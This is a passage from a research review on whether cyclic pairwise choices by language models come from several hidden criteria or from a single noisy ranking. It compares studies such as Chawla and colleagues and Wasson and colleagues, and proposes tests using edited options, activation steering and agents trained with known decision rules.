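In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested three language models as judges of long answers to questions. They asked each question three times at temperature 0 and used the majority verdict. GPT-4o cycled in 4.7 percent of cases, Llama-4-Scout in 12.2 percent and Gemini-2.5-flash in 15.3 percent. Asking three times reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove position bias if the answers stay in the same order.

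These rates aren't directly comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, because Jahan and colleagues leave out cases where the first two comparisons already rule out a cycle, as when a judge prefers answer B to both A and C. Excluding them raises the cycle rate expected from coin flips.

| Study | Models | Cycle rate | Expected from coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Largest models | Below 1% | 25% |
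| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0 to 8.5% | 25% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9 to 22.9% | 25% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Three judges | 4.7 to 15.3% | 33 to 50%, depending on which cases they left out |
| Buchanan and Foster | Twelve models | 0 to 14.3% | 50% |

### Whether the choices express preferences

A forced choice always produces an answer, even from a model that has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared the values that 24 models stated with the choices they made in dilemmas. The two matched better when the models could abstain or give a neutral answer while stating their values, which let the researchers exclude weak preferences. When the models could also abstain in the dilemmas, they gave so many neutral answers that the correlation fell to around zero or below. Many forced choices may therefore come from models that would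 have given a neutral answer if allowed, and a cycle among such choices can be explained without several criteria.

Allowing ties doesn't always help. When Xu and colleagues let their judges declare a tie, both position bias and cycles increased.

Requiring the model to perform the task it picks is only a partial answer. Wang and colleagues compare this with paying people according to their choices, which gives them a reason to choose carefully. But experimenters already know that people want money. Having to do a task gives a model a similar reason only if it cares which task it does, which is what the experiment is meant to test.

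Some reproducible choices also depend on features that few people would call values. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined 29 features of short answers, including length, alphabetical order and the sound of the words. Models had strong and reproducible preferences for or against some of them. Unlike position, alphabetical order is a criterion in the sense used here, because it ranks the options consistently. If a model combined alphabetical order, length and popularity by majority rule, its choices could cycle. That cycle would come from several criteria but wouldn't be evidence of competing drives or moral views.

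### Why cycles become rarer as models improve

One explanation for the capability trend is that better models make fewer mistakes and their answers depend less on how researchers ask the question. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) supports this. On multiple-choice questions with known answers, larger models had much less position bias, and asking models to think step by step reduced the bias in almost all of them.

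Reasoning may account for part of the trend that Wang and colleagues found. The six least capable models they tested all answered without reasoning first, while the six most capable could all reason. On the Quora questions, models that could reason had less than half the average position bias of those that couldn't. But when Xu and colleagues asked their judges to reason before answering, cycles became more common even though position bias fell.

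Alternatively, training might merge several criteria into one scale. A weaker model might weigh its criteria differently in each comparison, while a stronger one might use fixed weights and so never cycle. Some evidence from Mazeika and colleagues fits this. They showed models one outcome at a time and trained a simple linear formula to predict each outcome's utility from the model's internal activity. The formula worked better for larger models. Because the models saw each outcome alone, the information about its value was available before any comparison.

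This still doesn't show that the model itself combines the criteria. A linear formula is a weighted sum, so it could combine separate features that the model never combines. Mazeika and colleagues also didn't show that weaker models have several criteria that larger models merge.

The cycle rates don't favour either explanation, several criteria or a single ranking with noise. A judge with a single ranking that erred in 4 to 9 percent of its choices would cycle as often as GPT-4-Turbo did. Majority rule can produce fewer cycles than that. In the benchmark comparisons by Gordienko and colleagues, about 2 percent of the sets of three models gave an intransitive result. An agent that decides by a majority of its criteria can therefore cycle less often than an agent with one criterion and some noise.

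A falling cycle rate is just as ambiguous. It could come from a series of models with a single ranking whose error rate falls from 20 to 5 percent, or from a series that makes no errors but combines several criteria, using weights that become more stable from pair to pair.

| | Cycle rate, weaker model | Cycle rate, stronger model | Cycles that recur when someone repeats the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
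| One ranking with fewer errors | 16% | 4.75% | 11%, then 4% |
| Several criteria with steadier weights | 16% (assumed) | 4.75% (assumed) | 100% |

The two series have the same trend, but nearly all the cycles in the first disappear when someone repeats the questions. Position bias can also produce cycles that recur, as long as the options stay in the same order. If that bias decides every answer, swapping the options in all three pairs reverses the cycle, but a cycle that comes only from the options' content stays the same. Chawla and colleagues controlled for such effects and still found inconsistencies that one ranking with simple noise couldn't explain.

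## Whether several hidden rankings explain language models' cycles

Two studies from 2026 tested whether several hidden rankings could explain a language model's inconsistent choices, and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Chawla and colleagues found that several rankings often predict the choices better than one. Wasson and colleagues found that one ranking fits most sets of choices, while a mixture of rankings fits few. Much of the disagreement arises because each team tested the explanation it rejected by a stricter standard than the one it favoured.

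### A test that one ranking fails

Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. In three tasks, the models chose the funnier of two jokes, the more populous of two US cities and the isotope with the longer half-life. In the fourth, taken from the Moral Machine experiment, the models chose which of two pedestrians a runaway car would kill. The models saw every pair under four wordings and in both orders.

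The researchers first tested strong stochastic transitivity, the strict condition that holds when each option has one score and all comparisons are equally noisy:

1. They ranked the items by how often each one won.
2. For every three items in that order, they measured how far the rate for the first over the third fell short of the larger of the other two rates. They then averaged these shortfalls.
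3. They simulated 1,000 data sets in which each pair's rate depended only on the gap between the two items' overall win rates, and compared the simulated shortfalls with the real one.

The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every case, and remained so within each combination of wording and order. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

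Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with independent noise can explain the choices. But a single ranking can fail their test if some pairs are harder to compare than others. Choices can also fail it without forming a cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024), whose work the test adapts, shows this by adding a cyclical component to a consistent ranking. Suppose A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and A beats C by 2. A cyclical component of strength 1 changes these margins to 2, 2 and 1. Strong transitivity now fails, but the ranking is still A, B, C. C would beat A only if the component's strength were above 2.

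The controls for order also have a gap, because position bias can still produce a cycle when the order is fixed. Suppose B scores 0.75 more than A, C scores 0.75 more than B, and the model adds 1 to whichever option comes first. If the researcher always lists the options alphabetically, the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Chawla and colleagues average the two orders in their main analysis, but they also combine the four wordings there. Their reported controls separate the wordings but fix the order.

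The labels could also distort the results. According to the published procedure, the researchers drew two random letters for each pair and used the same letters for every wording and order. A model biased towards certain letters would then lean towards the same item each time the pair came up.

### Fitting several rankings

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with several rankings. It builds on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option one score and turns the difference between two scores into a choice rate with the logistic formula. Their mixture version has several sets of scores:

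P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^(−dₖ))].

For each choice between options i and j, the agent draws ranking k with probability πₖ. It then flips a coin with probability αₖ, and otherwise chooses based on dₖ, i's lead over j in ranking k's scores. The coin flips are there because language models often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases, or say they are picking at random.

The researchers allowed up to five rankings and summarised each fit by its effective number of components, exp(−Σ πₖ log πₖ). This number is 2 for two equally common rankings and about 1.4 for a split of 90 to 10 percent. Asterisks mark four fits that did not converge well.

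| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

One ranking was enough to fit eight of the 28 cases. All eight had failed the strong-transitivity test under every wording and order, so by the study's own results, failing that test is a poor sign of several rankings.

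Chawla and colleagues tested the method on simulated choices and report that it recovers up to four rankings well but does worse with five. The simulations they list used one, two, three and five rankings, but not four. All the choices were generated from the mixture model, so the tests show that the method can find hidden rankings that exist, but not whether it would report several when the choices come from one ranking with some hard comparisons. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that choices between pairs can identify two Bradley–Terry rankings of five or more items, apart from exceptional cases. That proof also assumes that the Bradley–Terry form is correct.

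The best evidence for several rankings comes from prediction. Chawla and colleagues hid all the choices for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden choices. They repeated this until they had hidden every pair once. The mixture matched or beat a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-life tasks. Overfitting can't explain these gains, and neither can a bias toward certain letters, which wouldn't help predict a new pair. On jokes and city populations the gains were small or absent, even though nine of those 14 fits had an effective number above 1.5.

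However, the mixture only had to beat Bradley–Terry models with one set of scores, with and without coin flips. These models can predict badly even when the options have a consistent order. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows this for chess ratings, which use the same formula. Suppose an agent picks A over B and A over C 55 percent of the time, and B over C 95 percent. The formula scores B above A because B's win rates add up to 140 percent and A's to 110. Bertrand and colleagues predicted the results of real games better by giving each player two numbers instead of one. When the results are consistent, this amounts to one ranking plus a second number for how decisively each player wins or loses. Chawla and colleagues didn't test the mixture against a model of this kind.

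They concede that they can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated between comparisons. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, describes how a model with such correlations can allow for systematic cycles and still rank all the options.

### Moral views and city populations

Some of the fitted rankings resemble familiar moral views. On the Moral Machine task, Gemma 4 31B had one ranking, which favoured saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Chawla and colleagues also fitted the model to human answers and found three rankings. The most common, with a weight of 59 percent, resembled Gemma 4's. The second, at 26 percent, favoured saving doctors and executives over children and pregnant women, and the third had no clear relation to Gemma 4's. The human answers came from many people, so these rankings may belong to different people.

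The rankings inside a single language model were harder to interpret. Following one of Gemma 3 12B's two main rankings would mean saving pregnant women but sacrificing a child in a stroller. Chawla and colleagues say this model's rankings match neither of the two main human views.

The results on city populations are a serious problem for interpreting these components as values, because factual confusion can produce several components without any competing goals. Population is the only correct criterion in that task, yet OLMo 3 7B had 4.9 effective components, as many as any model had on the moral task. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to "structured confusion" about particular cities. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its dominant one.

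In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein found a similar pattern in GPT-4o's factual errors. The model made the same mistakes when they reworded or translated a question, but often gave inconsistent answers when they asked for the same information in a substantially different way. Such errors are much more regular than random noise, and explaining them doesn't require a conflict of values.

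Chawla and colleagues attribute several components to different values on the moral task and to confusion on the factual ones. This is plausible, but it relies on knowing what the task is about, since the same statistical model is fitted to both kinds of task. A language model could also be confused about a moral dilemma. A single component doesn't show that a language model knows the answer, either. On half-lives, Chawla and colleagues suggest that language models with partial knowledge have several rankings, while those with none have one uninformative ranking.

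Different components could also correspond to different wordings, because the researchers fitted the mixture to choices pooled over all four wordings and both orders. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open-weight models while varying the wording and the persona each model was told to adopt. In most models, changing the task instruction or the symbols for the answers shifted the responses more than paraphrasing the persona or the question did. If a model ranked the jokes one way when told it was a comedian and another way when not told this, the pooled choices would be a true mixture of rankings, but the researchers' wording would have caused the mixture.

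### Seven moral principles

Wasson and colleagues kept such conditions separate. They asked five models which of two short scenes was morally worse. Each scene violated one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity. In one scene, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and in another, a US ambassador jokes abroad about how stupid Americans are. The researchers used six groups of seven scenes, from the most to the least severe, and presented every pair within each group in both orders. This gave 12 sets of choices for each model, or 60 in total.

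The researchers read each choice rate from the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as the first token of its answer. These rates have no sampling error, so they could check directly whether each set of rates satisfied a condition. For the mixture, they checked whether any weighting of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduced all 21 rates.

| Model | Sets that fit one ranking | Sets that fit one ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair | Sets that fit a mixture of rankings |
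|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All (out of 60) | 36 (60%) | 8 (13%) | 13 (22%) |

The first column uses weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that the model follow the ranking at least half the time on every pair. Even so, coin flips would produce a consistent ranking of seven options only about once in 400 tries.

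However, position bias can also produce a consistent ranking. A model that always chose the first scene would appear to rank the principles perfectly if the researchers listed them in a consistent order, and swapping the scenes would reverse the ranking. Something close to this happened in three cases, one each for Llama 4, Gemini and Grok. In each case, the model chose the same position before and after the swap in 20 of 21 comparisons, so its ranking reversed except for one pair of principles. Those three cases account for six of the 36 sets that fit one ranking.

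Swapping the scenes changed the ranking, or the list of cycles, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity (87 percent). In two of the four that stayed the same, GPT-5.2 had a consistent ranking. In the other two, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek cycled over the same three scenes: a staff member interrupting a mayor's speech, a boy comparing a woman to her overweight bulldog, and a former general saying he would never buy American products.

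Position can't explain these two cycles, and neither model's choices in that group fit a mixture of rankings in either order. These cycles are therefore the best candidates in either study for ones that come from how a model compares the options. But Wasson and colleagues used only one wording, and the mixture test covers all 21 pairs at once, so the three scenes in each cycle may not be the reason the choices failed the test.

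### How the same choices support both conclusions

Si's example of choice rates that fit one ranking but no mixture also shows why the two studies reached different conclusions. A model that chose A over B and B over C 90 percent of the time, but A over C only 60 percent, would fail Chawla and colleagues' test of a single ranking. Under Wasson and colleagues' tests, the same rates would fit a single ranking but not a mixture.

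A mixture would still predict these rates better than a single Bradley–Terry ranking.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rates | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| One Bradley–Terry ranking | 68% | 68% | 82% |
| The same with coin flips | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Closest mixture of rankings | 83% | 83% | 67% |

The closest mixture uses the ranking A, B, C two-thirds of the time, and B, C, A and C, A, B a sixth of the time each. These are Condorcet's three rankings, and they count as 2.4 effective components. But the same rates could come from a model that has one ranking and difficulty comparing A and C. So if a mixture predicts a model's choices better than a single Bradley–Terry ranking does, that is weak evidence that the model has several rankings.

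Wasson and colleagues' mixture test also applies to Chawla and colleagues' model. Both the coin flips and the logistic noise in that model are equivalent to drawing rankings at random, so any rates it produces would pass. Chawla and colleagues didn't report this test for their own data. If the language model's choices failed it, the mixture could be a useful approximation but not an exact account of how the language model chooses.

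Wasson and colleagues' figure of 22 percent, however, probably understates how well mixtures fit. The test allows only for rounding error, so a tiny deviation counts as a failure. A model that chose A over B and B over C 99.9 percent of the time and A over C 97 percent would fail. GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 both had sets that followed one ranking at least 90 percent of the time on every pair but didn't fit a mixture. Wasson and colleagues didn't report how far the failing sets were from passing.

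This also complicates the comparison with people. Wasson and colleagues followed the design of *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025), which found that the choices of all 28 participants were consistent with both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. But experimenters have to estimate a person's choice rates from a limited number of answers, so the test has to allow for sampling error.

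The two studies also tested different models on different tasks. Wasson and colleagues turned off reasoning, while Chawla and colleagues let reasoning models generate their reasoning first and used only the final answer.

### The pooling artifact

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets of choices, the choices looked much more orderly. The four models whose averages fit a mixture of rankings also fit a single ranking, and all four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. Gemini is one of the four, although none of its 12 individual sets fits a mixture.

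Opposite cycles cancel out when pooled, so sets that don't fit a mixture of rankings can average out to one that does. Pooling sets that all fit a mixture can't produce one that doesn't, because any average of mixtures is also a mixture. Pooling can also hide a misfit to a single ranking, but there it can create one too, since sets that each fit a different ranking can average out to one that fits none.

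The pooled rankings of DeepSeek and Grok match none of the separate sets, but Wasson and colleagues' table shows that GPT-5.2's pooled ranking is identical to its ranking in the fourth severity group, in both orders. The artifact was therefore weakest in GPT-5.2, the model with the most stable choices. Wasson and colleagues mistakenly write that GPT-5.2's pooled ranking also matches none of the sets.

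Pooling could bias Chawla and colleagues' results towards several rankings, since it can make a mixture fit better and make consistent choices fail strong transitivity. The size of any bias is unclear because they didn't fit the mixture separately for each wording.

### Whether the model contains the rankings

Chawla and colleagues call a language model a "parliament of thoughts" and suggest that it absorbs conflicting values from the millions of people who wrote its training text and from the people who rated its answers. But they don't claim that the model literally contains several rankings.

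Taking the mixture of rankings literally would be hard to defend for a model that answers immediately. Wasson and colleagues explain that such a model always produces the same probabilities for the same prompt, and that chance enters only when the software picks a token from them. The model therefore can't draw a ranking at random and then choose by it. At most, it could combine several rankings in the same way every time, and the mixture would then describe its probabilities and not a process of drawing rankings.

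A reasoning model could come closer to picking one of several rankings at random. It writes many tokens before it answers, so an early random choice of words could lead it to think about a pedestrian's age in one attempt and their profession in another. Chawla and colleagues didn't analyse the reasoning. They acknowledge that their components have no confirmation beyond the choices themselves, and suggest looking for it in the reasoning text or in the model's internal activity.

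## Interventions that could tell the explanations apart

Rankings that predict a language model's choices may have no counterpart inside the model. Collecting more choices of the same kind can't settle whether they do, because majority rule over enough criteria can reproduce any pattern of pairwise choices, and so can a single function that compares two options directly. But the explanations make different predictions about what happens when someone changes the options or the agent. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traced the reversal behind a worm's preference cycle to one type of sensory neuron in this way.

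### Changing the flats

Removing a criterion is a poor test of these explanations, because the cycle ends under majority rule, selective integration and regret. Suppose flat A scores 1 on price, 2 on size and 3 on location, B scores 2, 3 and 1, and C scores 3, 1 and 2. If the three flats are in the same building, location no longer separates them. B then beats A on both remaining criteria and C ties with each flat, so majority rule no longer produces a cycle, except by chance when coin flips break the ties.

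Improving a flat on a criterion where it is already the best is more informative. In the last column of this table, A's location score rises from 3 to 4.

| How the agent chooses | Original flats | Location removed | A's location raised to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | B over A, C over B, A over C | B over A, two ties | B over A, C over B, A over C |
| One criterion, drawn at random for each choice | The same cycle, each step 67% of the time | B over A always, the other pairs 50% | The same cycle, each step 67% of the time |
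| Selective integration, w = 0.7 | B over A, C over B, A over C | B, C, A | A, C, B |
| Regret, squared differences | A over B, B over C, C over A | B, C, A | A, B, C |
| Plain sum | Three ties | B, C, A | A first, B and C tied |

The extra point for A doesn't change how any criterion ranks the flats. Majority rule, which *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) calls "tallying", uses only those rankings, so the choice between A and B should stay the same. Under selective integration, the choice should switch from B to A, because the extra point raises A's total against B from 5.1 to 6.1, above B's 5.7.

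If w is below 0.5, a one-point improvement is too small to overturn B's lead, so the cycle survives under selective integration too. A two-point improvement overturns the lead for any w above zero. If the agent adds up the square roots of the differences, the improvement must be more than two points, and it must be larger still if the agent plays down large differences more strongly. The experimenter should try improvements of several sizes. The larger the improvement a cycle survives, the better the evidence that the agent counts wins.

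Majority rule also predicts that a tiny change in one score can break the cycle. Suppose A's location score is 2.1, just above C's score of 2. A majority-rule agent still has the cycle, but if A's score falls to 1.9, C beats A on location and the agent ranks the flats C, B, A. The same change leaves the ranking at C, B, A under selective integration with w = 0.7, and at B, C, A under regret with squared differences.

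Neither change can distinguish majority rule from drawing one criterion at random, since both rules depend only on how the criteria rank the flats. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to repeat each choice many times. When A's location score drops from 2.1 to 1.9, the rate of choosing A over C falls from 90 to 10 percent for a majority-rule agent that errs in a tenth of its choices, but only from 67 to 33 percent for an agent that draws a criterion at random.

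### Editing one attribute in the prompt

None of the studies described here started with a repeatable cycle in a language model, changed one criterion and checked whether the cycle changed as majority rule predicts. Researchers have tried many of these steps separately.

Finding a suitable cycle may be difficult. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the held-out choices of seven recent models. An experimenter would probably have to build options like the flats, describe them in numbers, and keep only the cycles that reappear when the choices are repeated and when the options are shown in reverse order.

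The experimenter could then edit one number. If the cycle survives large improvements that leave every ranking intact, but ends when a small change reverses a ranking, that is good evidence for majority rule. If a moderate improvement ends the cycle without reversing any ranking, that counts against majority rule, but the agent could still have several criteria and combine them in another way. As a control, the experimenter should also edit something irrelevant, such as the listing number, because any change to a prompt might disturb a fragile cycle.

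A cycle could also persist because the model treats location scores of 3 and 4 as equal. The experimenter can test this by offering two flats that differ only in price and location, and checking whether the model will accept a slightly higher price for the extra point. If the improvement is very large, the model may instead treat the score as a mistake or assume that such a good location comes with hidden drawbacks.

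*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) varied products' prices and ratings in more than 80,000 shopping trials with 17 models. Price had a much stronger effect when the two products had the same rating. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers also made the prices equal, so the models had been responding to the price itself and not to something correlated with it. The study suggests that models decide by ratings first and by price when ratings are equal, but a weighted sum can produce the same pattern, because a price difference decides more choices when no difference in ratings opposes it.

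*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a similar experiment with eight products on a page. The researchers randomised the products' positions and promotional tags, and randomly changed their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. This shows how much each attribute matters to an agent. To look for cycles, though, they would have had to offer the products in pairs.

Telling a model how to weigh its criteria is less reliable than editing the options. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking of 16 values as a standing instruction. A few models then made choices that matched their ranking somewhat better, but many, including all the Claude models, made choices that matched it less well. An experimenter who tells a model to ignore location therefore can't assume that it will.

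### Asking about each criterion separately

An experimenter could also ask the model which flat in each pair is better on price, on size and on location, and then check whether the majority of the three answers predicts its overall choice. The results would support majority rule if the answers on each criterion form a consistent ranking and their majority predicts which new sets of flats will produce cycles, and in which direction. They would count against it if the majority gives a consistent ranking of flats over which the model's choices cycle. The experimenter has to fix the list of criteria in advance, because any pattern of choices will fit some list.

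Developers already collect answers of this kind when they have a language model judge responses against a checklist. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of using the checklist on 100 prompts. The judge, Qwen3-14B, either read the whole checklist and compared two responses overall, or compared them on one item at a time. They asked each question five times and averaged over both orders of the responses. Cycles were less common on single items than with the whole checklist, but both methods often produced them when there were enough responses to compare.

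The cycles within single items are evidence against the simplest version of the several-criteria explanation. An item that produces a cycle isn't a criterion in the sense used here, though it could combine several, as an item about being "clear and polite" would. We would expect the drop in cycles if some of them came from combining items, but the judge may also make fewer mistakes on a narrower question. Zhang and colleagues didn't report the most important comparison here, which is whether a majority of the item verdicts predicts the cycles in the overall verdicts.

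Separate questions don't guarantee independent answers. People who like something overall tend to rate all its qualities more highly, which psychologists call the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate questions as its main method partly to avoid this effect. But *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found some halo in all 12 language models it tested as essay judges. After allowing for other influences on the scores, the correlation between a judge's scores for different traits averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. On two sets of essays where people and models scored the same traits, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters.

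A halo effect could produce a false positive in this design. If a model's overall preference for flat B influences its answers about price and size, most of those answers will match its overall choice even if it never counted criteria. With flats, the experimenter can avoid this by asking each question in a new conversation and showing only the relevant facts, such as the two prices. This is much harder with essays, because a judge of an essay's organisation has to read the whole essay.

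### Strengthening or weakening a criterion inside the model

A language model's internal activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a feature of the text, then steer the model by adding or subtracting a multiple of that direction while it runs. If a model had separate directions for price, size and location, an experimenter could weaken one criterion gradually without changing the flats.

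Gradually weakening a criterion is a better test than removing it completely. Suppose price and size each keep a weight of 1 while steering changes the weight of location. Under majority rule, location's weight is the number of votes it gets.

| How the agent chooses | Weights of location at which the flats form a cycle |
|---|---|
| Majority rule | Above 0 and below 2 |
| Selective integration, w = 0.7 | 0.63 to 1.26 |
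| Regret, squared differences | 0.5 to 3 (opposite direction) |
| Weighted sum | None |

A majority-rule agent keeps cycling until location has almost no weight left. If an agent instead draws one criterion at random, its choice frequencies change more gradually as location loses weight. When it draws location half as often as each of the others, it chooses B over A 80 percent of the time and follows each of the other two steps in the cycle 60 percent of the time.

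The several-criteria explanation gains support if steering the model on location changes the cycle as predicted but leaves its separate answers about price and size unchanged. If every direction that affects location affects price and size just as much, the model may not have separate criteria, or the experimenter may not have found them. The experimenter also has to present the options in both orders, and to repeat the test with random directions of equal size because any large disturbance can break a cycle.

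Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, came close to steering one criterion. They found a direction that separates short-term from long-term answers, then asked Qwen3-32B to choose between money now and more money later. Without steering, the later amount had to be 2.67 times as large, on average, before the model chose it. Strong steering towards the short term raised this ratio to 8.34, and strong steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. Random directions of equal size had smaller and less consistent effects. Mráz and Shenk warn that their direction may also carry related features, such as how abstract or urgent an answer is. The choices had only two attributes, amount and delay, which is too few to test majority rule.

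*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) tests directions for ten human values, including on dilemmas where they conflict. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) studied conflicts between pairs of values, as when a user asks how to knock down a wasp nest and a helpful answer could be harmful. They steered Qwen2.5-7B one way and then the other, and used another model to score how well each reply preserved each value, from 0 to 100. Across eight pairs of values, steering moved the gap between the two scores by an average of 59.0 points with directions fitted to the pair itself, 42.8 with directions assembled from other pairs, and 3.2 with random directions.

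When Che and Wu steered a conflict with a direction fitted to a different pair of values, the gap still moved by more than ten points the intended way in 86 percent of 90 comparisons. Using such a direction to weaken one value would therefore probably change others as well. Their assembled directions also can't reveal a cycle, because the method gives each value one number in any internal state and treats each conflict as the difference between two of those numbers. To look for cycles, an experimenter would have to fit each pair separately and check whether the margins around a loop cancel.

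In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) report the largest effect on choices. They scored several thousand tasks based on Gemma-3-27B's choices and found a direction in the model's activity that predicted the scores of new tasks (correlation 0.87). They then presented pairs of tasks in both orders, adding the direction to the model's activity on the text of one task and subtracting it on the text of the other. The model chose the first task about 1 percent of the time at one end of the range of steering strengths and 99 percent at the other. A random direction had no effect.

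This is strong evidence that a signal of overall value can control a model's choices, but such powerful steering would end almost any cycle, whatever its cause. Gilg and colleagues also assumed that each task has one score, and they don't claim that their direction is the only one that tracks preferences. The same steering didn't work on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. Their direction could be more useful here for reading values than for changing them. If the reading for flat A stayed the same whether the alternative was B or C, this would count against explanations in which A's value depends on the comparison.

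A failed attempt at steering is hard to interpret. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that layer 26 gave the most accurate reading of whether a model was thinking short-term or long-term (99.2 percent), but steering worked best in layers 19 to 22. An experimenter who steered only at layer 26 might wrongly conclude that the feature has little effect. *The Value Axis* (2026) reports a general value signal that rose for words a model had learned to prefer, but raising it on an option in the user's text didn't make the model choose that option more often.

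*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) shows why steering experiments need random directions as a control. The researchers could use a model's internal activity to predict how committed it was to its next action. But their attempts to steer it towards a particular action succeeded in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as with a random direction. Without that control, those few successes might have looked like a small but real effect. The researchers also had no direction known to steer that model, so their failure doesn't show that steering it is impossible.

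### Training agents with known criteria

All these designs would be easier to trust if they gave the right answer for agents whose criteria we already know. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) built such agents for a different purpose in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to imitate 100 fictional choosers, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. Each chooser judged options by a weighted sum of five attributes, with random weights. The training data included 50 choices by each chooser but not the weights.

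The researchers then estimated the weights from the models' new choices. The estimated weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The answers correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 and 0.50, and at about 0.75 after the models were trained on examples of accurate answers. A model's own account of its criteria is therefore useful evidence, but it isn't enough to establish how the model chooses.

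None of these agents would cycle if it followed its weighted sum exactly. A fuller test would train other agents on majority rule, on a criterion drawn at random for each choice, on a single ranking with errors and on a direct comparison of the options. Mazeika and colleagues describe a way to train a model's choice probabilities to match a chosen target, which could be adapted for this. Someone who didn't know which agent was which would then apply the tests above and try to identify each agent's rule and number of criteria. If the tests also indicated several criteria in agents trained on one ranking, the same result in an ordinary language model would be weak evidence that it had several.

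Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights with a formula that assumes the agent adds up its criteria, but such a formula can also fit a majority-rule agent quite well. If the differences on three criteria are independent and follow the same normal distribution, adding them up predicts 84 percent of a majority-rule agent's choices. Random options also seldom reveal majority rule through cycles, since majority rule over three unrelated rankings of three options produces a cycle in only one of 18 cases. Such a test should therefore include many sets of options like the flats, along with edited versions of them.

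Researchers can also try these tests on simpler agents. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) uses choices generated from a known lexicographic semiorder, in which differences below 0.2 don't count. Software that follows an explicit rule like this is enough for testing methods that use only choices. It has no learned internal activity to steer, but small trained agents do. *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values* (2017) describes an agent with a separate module for each objective, whose designers can drop or reweight an objective after training. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) compares agents that have a module for each drive with agents that pursue a single combined reward. An experimenter could run the tests on both kinds of agent to check whether they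 detect the separate modules and report none in the agent with one reward.

It would be useful to compare agents that switch between goals with agents that combine them in every choice. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) presents a method for inferring a separate reward function for each of several goals from behaviour alone. The method assumes that the agent pursues one goal at a time, as the shifting-rankings explanation does, so it could misclassify a majority vote as a series of switches.

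A network trained on majority-rule choices might learn to compare options directly, without representing price, size and location separately. Steering might then correctly detect no separate criteria, even though the training rule used three. To distinguish this result from a failure of the test, the experimenter could build some agents with a separate module for each criterion and a fixed rule that counts the modules' votes.
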